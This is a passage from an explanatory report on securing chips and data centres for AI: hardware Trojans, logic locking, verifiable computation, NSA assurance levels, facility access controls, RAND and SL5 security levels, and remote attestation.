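| Trojans that became impractical to insert | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Average accuracy of the best key-guessing attack (50% is chance) | 53% | 69% |

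Power increases varied widely around the average. With multiplexers, power rose by 1% in an encryption circuit that started three-quarters full, but by 45% in a small processor that started half full. The timing overruns mean that some of the protected chips would have to run slightly slower.

"Impractical" is a judgement, meaning here that inserting the Trojan broke more than 25 manufacturing or design rules, or caused timing errors totalling more than 20% of a clock cycle. A patient attacker might repair some of these problems. All the impractical cases were in a circuit called Camellia, which was almost 99% full. TroLLoc gave much less protection to the other circuit, SEED, which was about 94% full. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method hinders attackers without stopping them entirely, and add that no winning team in a 2023 contest on the same problem stopped them either.

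The XOR version did better against Trojans, but an attacker could guess 69% of its key bits without a working chip, because the original circuits contained far more gates of some types than of their opposites. Locking equal numbers of each type and its opposite cut this to 56%, but left the Camellia layout only 87% full. The Trojan tests used the version without this correction, so the team has not shown that one XOR layout of Camellia can be both hard to alter and hard to unlock.

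A very small Trojan might still fit in a protected layout. Even the layout with the least free space had 185 open sites, and A2 needs 20. Those sites might be too scattered to use, however.

### Comparing chips from different makers

A buyer can run the same calculation on chips from different makers and compare the answers. If two chips disagree, the buyer knows that something is wrong but not which chip is wrong. With three, the system can accept the majority's answer and keep running.

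Suppose each of three chips has a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that at least two are compromised is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.7%

However, if all three handle the same secret, any one of them could leak it. The chance that at least one is compromised is

1 − 0.95³ = 14%

| Arrangement | Chance that compromised chips can get a wrong answer accepted | Chance that at least one chip can leak a secret |
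|---|---|---|
| One chip | 5% | 5% |
| Two chips, stop if they disagree | 0.25% | 9.8% |
| Three chips, accept the majority | 0.7% | 14% |

Voting therefore makes a wrong answer about seven times less likely, but a leaked secret nearly three times more likely. A partial remedy is to split a secret into random-looking pieces and never give one chip all of them. Bellemare describes masking, a version of this within a single chip, and warns that it reduces performance.

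The calculation also depends on the chips being independent. Flashbots points out that a handful of companies supply the professional design tools, and that the two largest, Synopsys and Cadence, also license common circuit blocks. Chips from different brands could therefore contain the same compromised block.

If 1 percentage point of each chip's 5% risk comes from a shared block that would compromise all three, the chance of a compromised majority doubles to about 1.5%. If the entire risk came from that block, the chance would be 5%, the same as using one chip without voting.

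Foundries may also collude. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) considered this a distinct possibility because so few companies could make the most advanced chips. They had heard that only four foundries would be able to manufacture at 14 nanometres or below.

### Using a slow, trusted chip to check a fast one

Wahby and colleagues proposed that a government or company could buy a fast chip from a foundry it doesn't trust and pair it with a slower one from an older foundry it trusts. The fast chip does the calculation and produces a proof that the answer is correct. The slow chip checks the proof, which for a suitable calculation takes less work than doing the calculation.

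The calculation must consist of additions and multiplications arranged in layers. The checker turns the claimed output into a polynomial and queries the fast chip for its value at a random point. A correct reply must be consistent with the layer before it, so the checker queries that layer next and continues back to the original input, which it already has. A false answer gives a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of this kind have the same value at very few points, so a cheating chip will almost certainly give inconsistent replies.

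For a calculation with d layers of G operations, the checker's work grows with d × log G plus the size of the input and output, instead of d × G. The chance that it accepts a wrong answer is less than

(log₂ G + 5d × log₂ G) / p

if the output is as wide as the other layers, where p is the size of the number system. With 20 layers of 16,384 operations and p of about 2⁶¹, that is less than one in a thousand trillion. This holds however clever the Trojan is, which no test or image of the chip can promise.

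Producing the proofs takes a great deal of computation. In earlier systems, it multiplied the work of the original calculation by at least 100,000, and usually by more than 10 million. Wahby and colleagues hoped to offset this overhead by exploiting the large difference between old and new manufacturing processes. Their system, Zebra, paired a 350-nanometre checker with a 7-nanometre worker. They did not manufacture the chips, but estimated their performance from simulations and a cost model.

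Zebra outperformed running everything on the trusted chip only when the two chips' manufacturing processes were more than a decade apart and the calculation involved tens of thousands of operations. Under those conditions, it was two to three times better on large number-theoretic transforms (a calculation used in signal processing and some encryption) and about twice as good on several hundred parallel elliptic-curve operations, which many security protocols use. Even at its break-even point, Zebra used orders of magnitude more resources than trusting the fast chip without checking it. On a transform of 1,024 numbers, the checker used more than 99% of the energy.

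Zebra's design also assumed a supply of data prepared in advance. At 10,000 calculations a second, a 10-terabyte drive would last one day, so somebody would have to deliver a new one daily. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) called this assumption "preposterous" and introduced a successor, Giraffe, which counts the preparation among the resources it uses. Giraffe breaks even when a job contains about 30 identical parts that can run in parallel, but checking still takes a very large amount of resources in absolute terms.

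A proof of correctness doesn't keep data secret, and a Trojan could still halt the fast chip. Zebra's designers assume that the fast chip can communicate only with the checker, which would remove the obvious ways to leak data. They treat preventing leaks through power use or electromagnetic signals as a separate problem.

### What would work for AI accelerators

Designers of leading AI accelerators could adopt locking and dense filling most easily by limiting them to the small parts of a chip that control start-up, keys and access to memory. If those parts used 1% of the chip's power, an 18% increase in their power use would add less than 0.2% to the total. Locking the whole chip would make less sense because most of an accelerator is memory and repeated arithmetic units, which an attacker could probably recognise anyway, and an 18% rise in power use would be expensive across a data centre.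 TroLLoc's largest test circuit had only about 16,500 cells, so somebody would first have to repeat the experiment on a realistic security block. A locked, densely filled layout would also help a laboratory detect tampering in photographs of the finished chip, since an attacker would have to disturb more of the original gates.

Split manufacturing looks much less practical. A company that needs the most advanced process would have to persuade its foundry to release unfinished wafers and find a trusted factory that could finish them without ruining too many.

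Running every calculation on accelerators from three makers would triple the hardware bill, so comparison is practical only as an occasional check, like the random rechecks that could expose HAMLOCK. Accelerators from different brands may also come from the same foundry, since TSMC makes advanced chips for both Nvidia and AMD. Even untampered accelerators may round numbers differently, so the comparison has to allow small differences, and an attacker could try to keep changes small enough to pass.

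Full proofs take too much computation to be practical for large AI models. *Game of Coding* (2026) still lists the computation needed to produce them as a fundamental bottleneck, and adds that most proof systems need exact arithmetic, whereas AI models use approximate numbers.

Checking individual matrix multiplications, which make up most of a large model's work, takes far less computation. A method that the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s tests whether C = AB by choosing a list of random numbers, r, and checking whether A(Br) equals Cr. For 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, this takes about 50 million multiplications, compared with 69 billion to recompute AB in the standard way. A trusted chip could check a sample of an accelerator's work this way, though it would still have to read all three matrices and allow for rounding.

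These checks could catch an accelerator that changes a model's answers, but not one that copies the model's weights. To protect secrets, an operator could keep long-term keys on a small trusted chip made with an older process, and let the accelerator communicate only through hardware from other suppliers. The accelerator would still process the weights and users' data, so the operator would rely on that isolation to keep them from leaking.

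## How do governments assure chip design and fabrication today?

Defences built into a chip's layout depend on the people who design that layout. The US government has long tried to control who designs its military chips by accrediting companies and requiring the armed forces to use them. Since 2022 it has also published guidance on protecting chips that unaccredited companies help to make.

### Accredited suppliers

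The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has a standing rule, DoD Instruction 5200.44, for chips designed, manufactured or adapted for a specific military use. The armed forces must buy these chips, and related services, from suppliers accredited by the Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency.

Accreditation covers services including design, fabrication, packaging and testing. Rambus explains that it comes with requirements for the people, buildings, computer systems and other suppliers involved. Accreditation therefore assesses an organisation and how it works, and does not certify that any particular chip matches its design.

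This rule doesn't cover most of the chips the military uses. The U.S. Air Force's *MQA Report* states that the vast majority of chips in American defence systems are commercial off-the-shelf products, and that the department develops custom chips only as a last resort. A standard server processor isn't custom-made for the military, so its manufacturer needs no accreditation even if the processor runs a critical system.

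Even for a custom chip, a project may find that no accredited supplier has the technology it needs. It can then request a waiver. Suppliers are most likely to be lacking at the leading edge, where a handful of foundries serve mainly commercial customers and depend on design tools, licensed circuit blocks and materials from many countries. The military buys too few chips to have much influence over how those foundries work.

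In a passage quoted by the Aerospace Corporation, the instruction also calls for protection of the supply chain where suppliers can tell that a part is for defence use. This makes sense against a saboteur who wants to tamper with one shipment, because they can't target the military's chips without knowing which ones they are. It helps much less against a Trojan that is built into every copy of a popular chip and stays dormant until someone triggers it.

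### Three levels, set by the harm a failure would cause

A 2019 defence act required the US Department of Defense to develop hardware assurance standards, according to slides from the National Cryptologic Foundation. The NSA drafted the standards for the Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a group of defence laboratories. Hardware assurance here means confidence, supported by evidence, that an adversary has not given a chip unexpected features or behaviour. The NSA's introductory report on the standards, *DoD Microelectronics* (2022), sets out three Levels of Assurance (LoAs).

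| Level | If the system fails | What happens to essential military capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| LoA1 | Government capability falls in a meaningful way | They remain available |
| LoA2 | The consequences are grave | They may degrade, but backups can take over and the failure does not spread across many systems |
| LoA3 | The consequences are extremely grave, possibly threatening the government's existence | They stop, and the failure may spread across many systems |

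The official who approves the project chooses the level for the whole system. Analysts then rate each important component by how badly its failure would affect that system.

The level determines which attacks the project must defend against. The NSA rates each attack by five factors. Access, technology and investment measure what the attacker needs to carry it out, while value of effect and targetability measure how useful it is to the attacker.

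| Factor | LoA1 attacks | Added at LoA2 | Added at LoA3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | One available point, such as one person without security clearance | One difficult point, such as one person with clearance, or several available points | Several difficult points |
| Technology | Existing public tools and research | Not yet available as a product, but with little risk of failure | Feasible, but somebody would have to develop it |
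| Investment | Up to about six person-years of expert work | Up to 50 person-years, across many specialities | A national priority for a state |
| Value of effect | Disables or subverts the system | Creates a weakness for later use | Degrades performance |
| Targetability | The attacker controls where and when it acts | It works on only some systems, and the attacker can't choose which | The attacker has little control |

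An attack that exceeds even one LoA1 limit belongs to a higher level. The reasoning is that attackers will prefer cheap methods that do exactly what they want, so every system needs protection from those, and only the most important systems also need protection from expensive or unpredictable ones. For example, weakening transistors so that chips wear out early would be an LoA3 attack if nobody could predict when the chips would fail.

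At LoA1, a defence therefore only has to push an attack past one of the limits, not make it impossible. For instance, it could mean that a lone insider would have to recruit a second person in another part of the company. The NSA's FPGA guide doesn't count merely obscuring the design as a defence, because attackers have tended to find ways around such measures quickly.

The definitions are concrete, but analysts could still disagree about how to apply them. Suppose a foreign-owned foundry added the A2 Trojan to a military chip. A foreign-owned company in the supply chain counts as one available point of access, and A2 gives its user precise control, so the attack rates as LoA1 on both factors. Technology is harder to rate because the NSA puts published academic research under LoA1 and capabilities identified by academic research under LoA2. The investment rating depends on whether finding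 the target in an unfamiliar layout would take more than six person-years, which nobody has measured.

### A worked example: the management controller

In a hypothetical example, a military server is part of an LoA3 system, and its main processor is rated LoA3. Analysts decide that losing the server's management controller (BMC) would cause only a "partial" loss of function. Within an LoA3 system, the NSA's table gives LoA1 to a component of negligible importance, LoA2 to one of partial importance, and LoA3 to anything more critical. The BMC would therefore be LoA2.

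However, the BMC has an unfiltered link to the processor. Under the NSA's rule, no networked component should have a lower level than another with which it has a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection. That raises the BMC to LoA3. The rule applies even if the two chips only share wires and never exchange messages in normal use.

The higher rating can then spread to other components, because the BMC also connects to the network cards, power supplies and GPUs, and any with an unfiltered link to it would need LoA3 as well. Designers could avoid this by putting a filter between the BMC and the processor that passes only a short list of harmless commands. The BMC might then keep its LoA2 rating, although the filter itself would presumably need LoA3.

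The original "partial" rating is also questionable, since whoever controls a BMC can switch the server off. The NSA warns about a similar case, in which subverting a simple component that distributes power could be catastrophic.

In its own example of an LoA3 aircraft, the ground-speed sensor is LoA1, the flight controls are LoA2 and the encrypted communications are LoA3. A reader commenting on *Levels of Assurance for DoD Microelectronics* (Schneier, 2022) was surprised that the sensor and flight controls were rated lower than the communications. Under the connection rule, those lower ratings are acceptable only if the components cannot interfere with more critical ones.

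A real project would face another difficulty with its BMC, which is often an off-the-shelf chip. In 2022 the NSA said it expected to publish guides for commercial chips at all three levels, but the public list in its *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, which includes the documents from August 2026, contains no such guides.

### The August 2026 documents

Until 2026 the NSA's detailed guides for defence projects covered FPGAs, whose owners configure them after manufacture. On 25 August 2026 it published a threat catalogue and an LoA1 best-practice guide for application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), which are chips designed for a particular purpose. According to *NSA Issues New Guidance to Address ASIC Security Threats* (Jamison, 2026), the LoA1 guide is the first of three planned reports on intentional threats to ASICs.

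The catalogue's 18 categories cover most of a chip's life. The guidance covers the design files, the foundry, the process information that a foundry gives designers, the cutting of wafers into dies, the loading of keys and settings, delivery, and the user documentation. A false instruction in a manual could, for example, lead an honest engineer to leave a test feature switched on.

Projects that follow the guide still have to use DMEA-accredited suppliers unless they request a waiver. If unaccredited companies do any of the work from design to delivery, the NSA advises extra checks on that work. Rambus reports that each project has to assess its own threats and can then choose among several defences.

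One of those defences may fill a gap in how foundries handle layout files. PQShield's *NSA releases best practices for security in ASIC development* describes checks that reconcile the layout after the designer has sent it out for manufacture. The checks must allow for the foundry's legitimate changes. PQShield, which licenses encryption circuits, calls them mandatory, but that is probably too strong because the NSA's guide offers a choice of defences.

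The guide also has important limits:

- It mainly covers chips with a single die in the package. Parts of it may apply to multi-chip modules and 3D packages, but these are outside its main scope.
- It excludes the firmware and software that run on the chip.
- It generally leaves the protection of secrets to other security rules, except where secrecy affects the chip's integrity.

AI accelerators would typically be a poor fit on the first two counts, since many combine several dies and all depend on firmware. If an accelerator is also an off-the-shelf product, neither the accreditation rule nor the ASIC guide was written for it.

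Civilian standards are less developed. NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) summarises a January meeting of companies, academics and officials. They called for common terminology, graded levels of assurance, and guidance on chiplets and AI hardware. They also suggested using purchasing requirements to give companies a financial reason to comply. These are recommendations for future work, so a commercial data centre does not have to follow them.

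### From a threat to its remedies: third-party IP

The NSA's FPGA guide, part of its *DoD Microelectronics* series (2022, updated in 2024), shows how the method works in practice. It lists nine threats, eight of which require defences at LoA1. One of the nine concerns licensed circuit blocks that a buyer receives as code.

In the threat description, an attacker could add a malicious function while the vendor is writing the block, while the block is being delivered to the buyer, or while it is stored at the buyer's design centre. A particular input or situation would later trigger the function. The guide asks the project to take five steps to address this threat.

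| Step | What it helps with |
|---|---|
| Buy from a vendor the department has authorised | Fake or unknown sellers |
| Accept only readable source code | Logic that reviewers could not otherwise read |
| Compare the file's digital fingerprint with one the vendor has signed | Changes during delivery |
| Put the file under version control on arrival | Changes during storage |
| Examine the code for malicious functions | Changes made at the vendor |

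Only the last step is likely to find a Trojan that the vendor added, because the vendor would sign the tampered file and its fingerprint would match. The NSA has published a separate review process for each of the three levels. *NSA DoD Microelectronics Third-Party IP Review Process for Level of Assurance 1* defines third-party IP in these reviews as functions whose development the designer does not control, so a free block from the internet needs the same scrutiny as one that costs a million dollars.

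In its FPGA guide, the NSA treats suppliers as possible sources of an attack. It makes the project responsible for verifying what they deliver, so a supplier's promise that its product is clean is not enough. Vendors often make verification harder by providing no evidence about security with their designs, according to Oberg (2024) in *How greater transparency from IP Vendors can enhance national security*.

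The requirement for readable code would also be hard to apply to every block in an ASIC, because some blocks arrive as finished layouts. The NSA acknowledges that a foundry may tell the customer only a block's size and how to connect it.

The guide offers more choice for dealing with the threat that an attacker replaces a genuine design tool with an altered copy. The project should run its tools on a protected computer, turn off automatic updates and check the vendor's signed fingerprint. If the fingerprint is missing or wrong, the project can either check that the chip's final configuration is logically equivalent to the original code or have a third party build the design again and compare the results. The third party should obtain its copy of the tool separately, and a different administrator should install it, so that one attacker can't easily tamper with both copies.

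If an employee of the tool company put a backdoor in the official release, a second build would not reveal it, because both copies would contain it. The NSA excludes that attack from LoA1 and deals with it at LoA2. A project that meets every LoA1 requirement may therefore still be vulnerable to an insider at its tool supplier.

### When several parties work together

The NIST paper of June 2025 considers what changes when attackers cooperate. Its method has five steps:

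1. Decide what the attacker wants.
2. Identify an attack that would achieve it.
3. Find the stages at which someone could carry it out.
4. Rate the danger from different combinations of people at those stages.
5. Decide which stages are worth the cost of protecting.

In the fourth step, Rekhi and colleagues first assume that every party is in the plot. They then remove one party at a time and lower the score according to how much knowledge or access the others lose.

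They apply this method to Trojans and to the theft of a design protected by logic locking. For the theft, they leave out the designer and whoever loads the key, because those people could reveal the secret without attacking anything. That leaves four groups:

- The integrator, who combines the circuit blocks, may know how the locked design is organised.
- The manufacturer has seen many companies' designs and may recognise familiar structures.
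- The tester has some inputs and the correct outputs.
- The user has a working chip.

If all four cooperate, the score is 10. The manufacturer is a strong adversary on its own, but it is more dangerous when it works with a user who can supply the working chip that the SAT attack needs. An integrator can also speed up the attack by dividing the circuit into smaller parts.

The scores rank plots but do not measure how much worse one is than another, so a fall from 10 to 8 isn't necessarily the same size as a fall from 8 to 6. Rekhi and colleagues suggest that analysts create their own scales if they care about something specific, such as how long an attack takes.

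The paper's argument about the number of Trojans is also incomplete, because more Trojans give inspectors more chances to find one. The paper argues that more conspirators will insert more Trojans, making it likelier that at least one escapes detection. If there are three Trojans, and inspectors have an independent 50% chance of finding each, the chance that they miss at least one is 87.5%, but so is the chance that they find at least one. A single discovery would probably lead them to search for others or reject the chip.

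NIST and the NSA appear to disagree about collusion because they measure different things. NIST rates how serious an attack would be if the parties cooperated, while the NSA considers an attack less likely if it needs accomplices. A plot that needs insiders at several well-protected points can therefore rank near the top of NIST's scale even though only LoA3 projects have to defend against it. Limiting that requirement to LoA3 is a reasonable way to divide a limited budget, but an LoA1 rating is not evidence that a chip could withstand such a plot.

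### Do these schemes check paperwork more than silicon?

A fair criticism is that much of this effort goes into clearances, approved suppliers and records, none of which shows what is in the finished chip. The National Academies warn that a handful of rogue transistors could in principle undermine a device. An auditor could inspect a factory's procedures thoroughly without seeing those transistors.

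A security clearance is an imperfect safeguard because, as the NSA acknowledges in a footnote, the government has no specific way to assess whether a person is likely to commit sabotage. The NSA considers redundancy an equally valid safeguard, which in practice could mean having a second person check the work.

The value of a second person's review depends on how reliably it catches malicious changes, which a signed review form does not show. Suppose 1 engineer in 1,000 is a saboteur, and a randomly chosen colleague reviews each change. If honest reviewers catch every malicious change, a saboteur succeeds only when the reviewer is also a saboteur and cooperates, so the chance that a given engineer successfully sabotages the chip is one in a million. If honest reviewers catch only half of malicious changes, the chance rises to about one in 2,000.

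The objection applies less to the parts of the guidance that require technical evidence. Equivalence checks and examinations of licensed code test the design itself. To confirm that an FPGA is genuine after assembly, a project can have a laboratory take apart a sample of the chips. But it may instead check each chip's cryptographic identity, which is evidence of where the chip came from, not of what its maker put in it. At LoA1, the project also doesn't have to defend against someone who altered the whole FPGA family at the design stage, a threat the NSA leaves to LoA2.

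The main argument for prevention is that detection is expensive and often comes too late. Reviewing a block of code once protects every chip made from it, and an engineer who finds a Trojan at that stage can delete it. Finding the same Trojan in a finished chip may mean discarding the whole batch and waiting months for replacements. Inspecting finished chips closely is also slow and usually destroys them.

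This argument is strong for attacks at the design stage, because code review and formal proof are better suited than photographs to finding them. It is weaker against a dishonest foundry, which controls its own records and can show auditors an orderly factory. A government that orders a custom chip can require the layout file, and a laboratory could then compare one randomly chosen chip with it. That could be enough to reveal an altered file or mask. Imaging a small chip made on an older process would take only days, so one comparison per design looks worthwhile for an LoA2 or LoA3 system.

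Buyers of commercial processors rarely have the layout file, so they must rely on the manufacturer's controls. Foreign governments have little reason to trust suppliers just because the Pentagon has accredited them, which is one argument for neutral international verifiers.

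## How can access to a hosting facility be controlled and proved?

Once a server is in place, its owner has to trust everyone who can reach it, in person or over a network. The usual American reference for controlling that access is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. It leaves many details to the organisation, such as how often to repeat a background check. The table lists the most relevant controls, with NIST's codes, in the order a person or a spare part would meet them.

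| Stage | Control | What the operator should do |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | PS-3 | Screen people before giving them access, and screen them again later |
| Authorisation | PE-2 | Keep an approved list of who may enter, and remove people who no longer need to |
| Entry | PE-3 | Check each person at the door |
| Escort | PE-2(3) | Accompany anyone without the required approval |
| Locked racks | PE-3(4) | Protect equipment with lockable casings |
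| Seals | PE-3(5), SR-9 | Use measures that prevent or reveal tampering |
| Incoming parts | PE-16, SR-10, SR-11 | Control deliveries, and inspect parts for tampering and forgery |
| Management network | SC-7 | Control connections at the network's boundaries |
| Logging | PE-6, PE-8 | Review entry logs and keep visitor records |
| Disposal | MP-6, SR-12 | Erase or destroy storage, and dispose of parts securely |

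Most of these measures are routine in the industry. Kleyman writes in *The New Front Line* (2026) that many operators long regarded physical security as important but not always strategic. Applying the measures consistently is harder on a site that is growing fast. Panellists at ISC West named human error as the main risk (SecurityInfoWatch, *Data Center Hyper Growth Is Outpacing Security Execution, ISC West Panel Says*, 2026).

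Background checks can't identify someone whom a spy recruits later, so staff should have access only to the areas their work requires. A technician who repairs servers in one hall doesn't need a badge for the others. Limiting cleaners' access matters as much as limiting engineers'. RAND, a US research organisation, describes in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) how attackers posing as overnight janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at a Japanese bank's London office, hoping to steal hundreds of millions of pounds.

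A badge reader identifies a badge, not its holder, and an intruder may follow someone in. Stricter sites use a vestibule with two interlocking doors, which admits one person at a time. Once a visitor is inside, an escort helps only if they can tell a normal repair from a suspicious one.

Under a two-person rule, no one works alone. NIST suggests rotating duties to make collusion harder. Suppose 2 of a site's 20 technicians work for a spy. They can work together every time if technicians choose their own partners, but if the operator pairs people at random, each has a 1 in 19 chance of being paired with the other on a given job.

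An electronic rack lock can record who opened it and when, but not what they did inside. A seal, such as a numbered sticker across the edge of a server's case, doesn't keep anyone out. It is useful only if somebody records its number and later checks it, and a skilled attacker may be able to copy the seal or remove it undamaged.

Physical access controls don't stop someone from logging in remotely to a server's management controller (BMC). Operators can put BMCs on a separate network and make administrators go through a gateway that checks and records each session. They should send the logs to a system that those administrators can't edit. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends starting from NIST's high-impact baseline and adding controls for management networks.

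Disposal is easy to neglect. RAND warns that storage devices thrown away without being wiped or destroyed give an attacker an easy, low-risk opportunity.

### One memory module, from fault to return to service

Suppose a memory module fails in a server that runs a customer's AI model. A well-run site could keep all the records in this example.

| Step | What the site records | Tampering this could reveal | Tampering it would miss |
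|---|---|---|---|
| The server reports errors and a repair ticket opens | Time, server, memory slot and number of errors | A repair with no fault behind it | A fault that someone faked |
| A manager approves the repair and moves the customer's work elsewhere | Names, server and permitted time | Work on another server or at another time | A manager who is part of the plot |
| A storekeeper issues a spare | Supplier, serial number and recipient | A part from outside the approved stock | A part that someone doctored before delivery |
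| Two technicians enter | Badge records and video | An unapproved visitor or a borrowed badge | A small device in an approved person's pocket |
| They open the case and swap the module | Rack-lock times, old and new seal numbers, photographs | An extra opening or a visible added device | A device fitted after the photograph |
| The server restarts | Module's serial number, memory size and speed, firmware fingerprints, attestation report | The wrong module or altered firmware | A device that leaves all these readings unchanged |
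| The server returns to service and the old module goes for destruction | Final approval, old serial number and proof of destruction | A missing module | Data that someone copied beforehand |

The restart check could miss an interposer like those in the 2025 memory attacks, because the server can still read the genuine module's serial number through the interposer. The attestation report would also be valid, because the processor and firmware have not changed.

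Inspecting the sockets is a better check. A person from another team could photograph them just before the case closes, stay until the new seal is on, and have a colleague elsewhere compare the photograph with one of an untouched server. This check would take a few minutes per repair, but it would not reveal a doctored chip on the module itself.

Repair tickets also deserve some suspicion. Servers often report memory errors through the BMC, so an intruder who controls the BMC might fake a fault to give an accomplice a reason to open the case.

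Comparing the records can reveal more than reading them separately. If a 20-minute job kept the rack open for an hour, a supervisor should ask why. An attacker who wants to retrieve an interposer has to open the case again, so two memory repairs on the same server within a few weeks would justify an inspection. A large site would need software to look for these patterns.

All these records belong to the operator. They can help an honest operator catch a dishonest technician, but a dishonest operator could falsify them.

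### What RAND's security levels require

RAND's report defines five security levels for protecting a model's weights, SL1 to SL5, each building on the one below. SL2 requires industry best practice throughout a company's computer security, but its physical and supply-chain measures are limited mainly to office security and a review of suppliers, and it does not cover insiders. The physical requirements become much stricter from SL3.

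| Level | Attackers to stop | Physical access | Hardware supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Guards or locks at all times; regular sweeps for intruders and unauthorised devices | Security-minded purchasing; suppliers' security in line with the company's own |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | More guards; a detailed log of all access; no devices near the weights | Code audits and security validation for all hardware in use |
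| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervision for everyone; rigorous, routine device inspections | Hardware made in-house or by an extremely reliable source; formal verification of key components |

RAND also recommends two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. It concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. The experts it consulted largely agreed about the lower levels but not about SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

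The hardware requirements are the hardest to meet, because an AI company can hire more guards but can't easily make its own accelerators, and only the chip's designer can provide the source code for an audit. RAND's levels focus on theft and don't cover tampering with a model's answers, so a site that meets a given level may be less well protected against sabotage.

### What later work on SL5 has added

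*The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a project in which AI companies, data-centre operators, chip suppliers and security specialists work out together how to reach SL5. The project's first draft standard came out in March 2026 as a set of additions to SP 800-53. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) assume an attack comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Unlike RAND, they also aim to protect models from tampering and disruption.

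The draft turns RAND's short descriptions into specific requirements:

- Only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times.
- Everyone else, including vendors' engineers, needs a continuous escort and a log of all their activities.
- Every entrance has a vestibule with multi-factor identification and sensors that detect people following others in.
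- Staff with the highest clearance go through vetting again every 13 months.
- Racks that process the most sensitive models weaken escaping electromagnetic signals by 100 decibels, which cuts their power ten-billion-fold.
- The company tests a sample of AI accelerators before accepting a delivery.

The accelerator tests would check that memory isolation works, that attestation reports are valid and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. They could expose a faulty or badly configured product. A chip containing a Trojan that activates only on a secret trigger would still pass, because all its advertised features would work.

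Current accelerators also fall short of the draft. Thiergart and colleagues note that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial vendors exclude physical attacks from the protection they promise. A buyer who wants better protection has to ask for it before the chip's design is final, years before delivery. This is why the Task Force is starting now to give companies the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It also doubts that private background checks are good enough, because companies can't use the sources available to a government.

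Official guidance is at an earlier stage. The agenda for a July 2026 NIST workshop (NIST, 2026) lists talks on the SL5 draft, a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft NIST study published on 27 July, examines threats and gaps in AI data centres and is open for comment until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, a law firm's summary, suggests that the study could eventually influence federal purchasing rules.

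### How a remote customer can get evidence

A customer who rents a server can't watch who enters the facility. They can ask for an independent auditor's report, but auditors usually check a sample of the operator's own records. Remote attestation provides evidence about the individual machine.

However, an attestation report does not prove where the machine is, because a processor would sign the same statement in a guarded hall as in an attacker's workshop. Timing its replies, as in the American plan to track exported chips, can narrow down the location, but not to one building. To prove that a chip is within a kilometre of a trusted server, the reply would have to arrive within 10 microseconds, but producing the signature can take longer.

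Proof of Cloud, which a group of confidential-computing companies set up after the 2025 memory attacks, keeps a public register of processors in known data centres. Members confirm each processor's location before adding its identifier. An attestation report can identify the individual processor, so customers can reject reports from unlisted processors even if the signature is valid. An attacker who buys a processor and extracts its key in a private workshop would therefore fail the check.

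An inspector registering a processor has to make sure that it is in the machine in front of them. A dishonest operator could have that machine forward the inspector's request to another machine elsewhere and return the other machine's reply. Disconnecting the machine being inspected from everything except the inspector's equipment would make this much harder.

A register entry is evidence of where a processor was on the day of the check. Repeat visits could reveal that someone has since moved it, but not that an insider has copied its key inside the approved building. The register's usefulness is therefore limited by how well that building controls access.

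Another approach uses a separate security chip that the cloud company controls. The customer gets one report from the processor and another from the security chip, and checks that both describe the same machine. This avoids a site visit, but the customer again has to trust the cloud company.

### Chips that detect physical attacks

Chips can also have built-in protection against tampering. In November 2026 AMD announced its Versal TR devices, which combine processors with logic that the buyer can configure. According to AMD's press release, republished by TechPowerUp as *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, the company bonds a second die full of sensors to the back of the main one. The chip will not start if someone tampers with or removes this second die.

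An attacker can use light to observe a chip's circuits through the silicon on its back. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (2026) acknowledges that academics used this method on older AMD chips to recover configuration data that should have stayed encrypted. AMD says those chips were not designed to resist such attacks, and advises owners to keep systems closed except when authorised staff are maintaining them. For riskier sites, AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* suggests enclosures that reveal or respond to tampering.

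Versal TR could guard keys in a network device, since *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists data-centre networking among the chips' intended uses. It would not protect a typical AI server's main processor or GPUs. AMD expects to supply samples in the second half of 2027 and begin production in the first half of 2028.

The protective die also can't stop someone from reading the connection to a separate memory module. Protecting that data requires better memory encryption. ServeTheHome reports that a related AMD chip, Versal Premium Gen 2, offers encryption with counters that change over time, which stops attackers from replaying old data. The changing counters should also prevent the repeated ciphertexts that the 2025 attacks exploited.

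Covering the back of a chip would make it harder to attack after delivery. But it would presumably also block the infrared inspection that Andrew Huang developed, so buyers would find it harder to check the chip for Trojans when it arrives.

### MIRI's design for rivals who share no trusted chip

All the arrangements above require the customer to trust a chip maker, an operator or both. Two rival states that agreed to limit their use of AI might trust neither. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way for one state to check the other's data centres without seeing its secrets. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit concerned with AI risk.

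Cankaya calls the data centre's owner the prover and the state checking it the verifier. Each assumes the other will cheat or spy if it can do so unnoticed. Neither would accept a monitoring chip the other had made, and Cankaya doubts they could agree on a shared one. Researchers in nuclear arms control tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

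The proposed system works as follows:

1. Devices called network taps copy the traffic entering and leaving a group of AI servers, and send the verifier only its hashes (digital fingerprints).
2. The prover keeps the traffic and recalculates the hashes, to confirm that the taps send nothing else.
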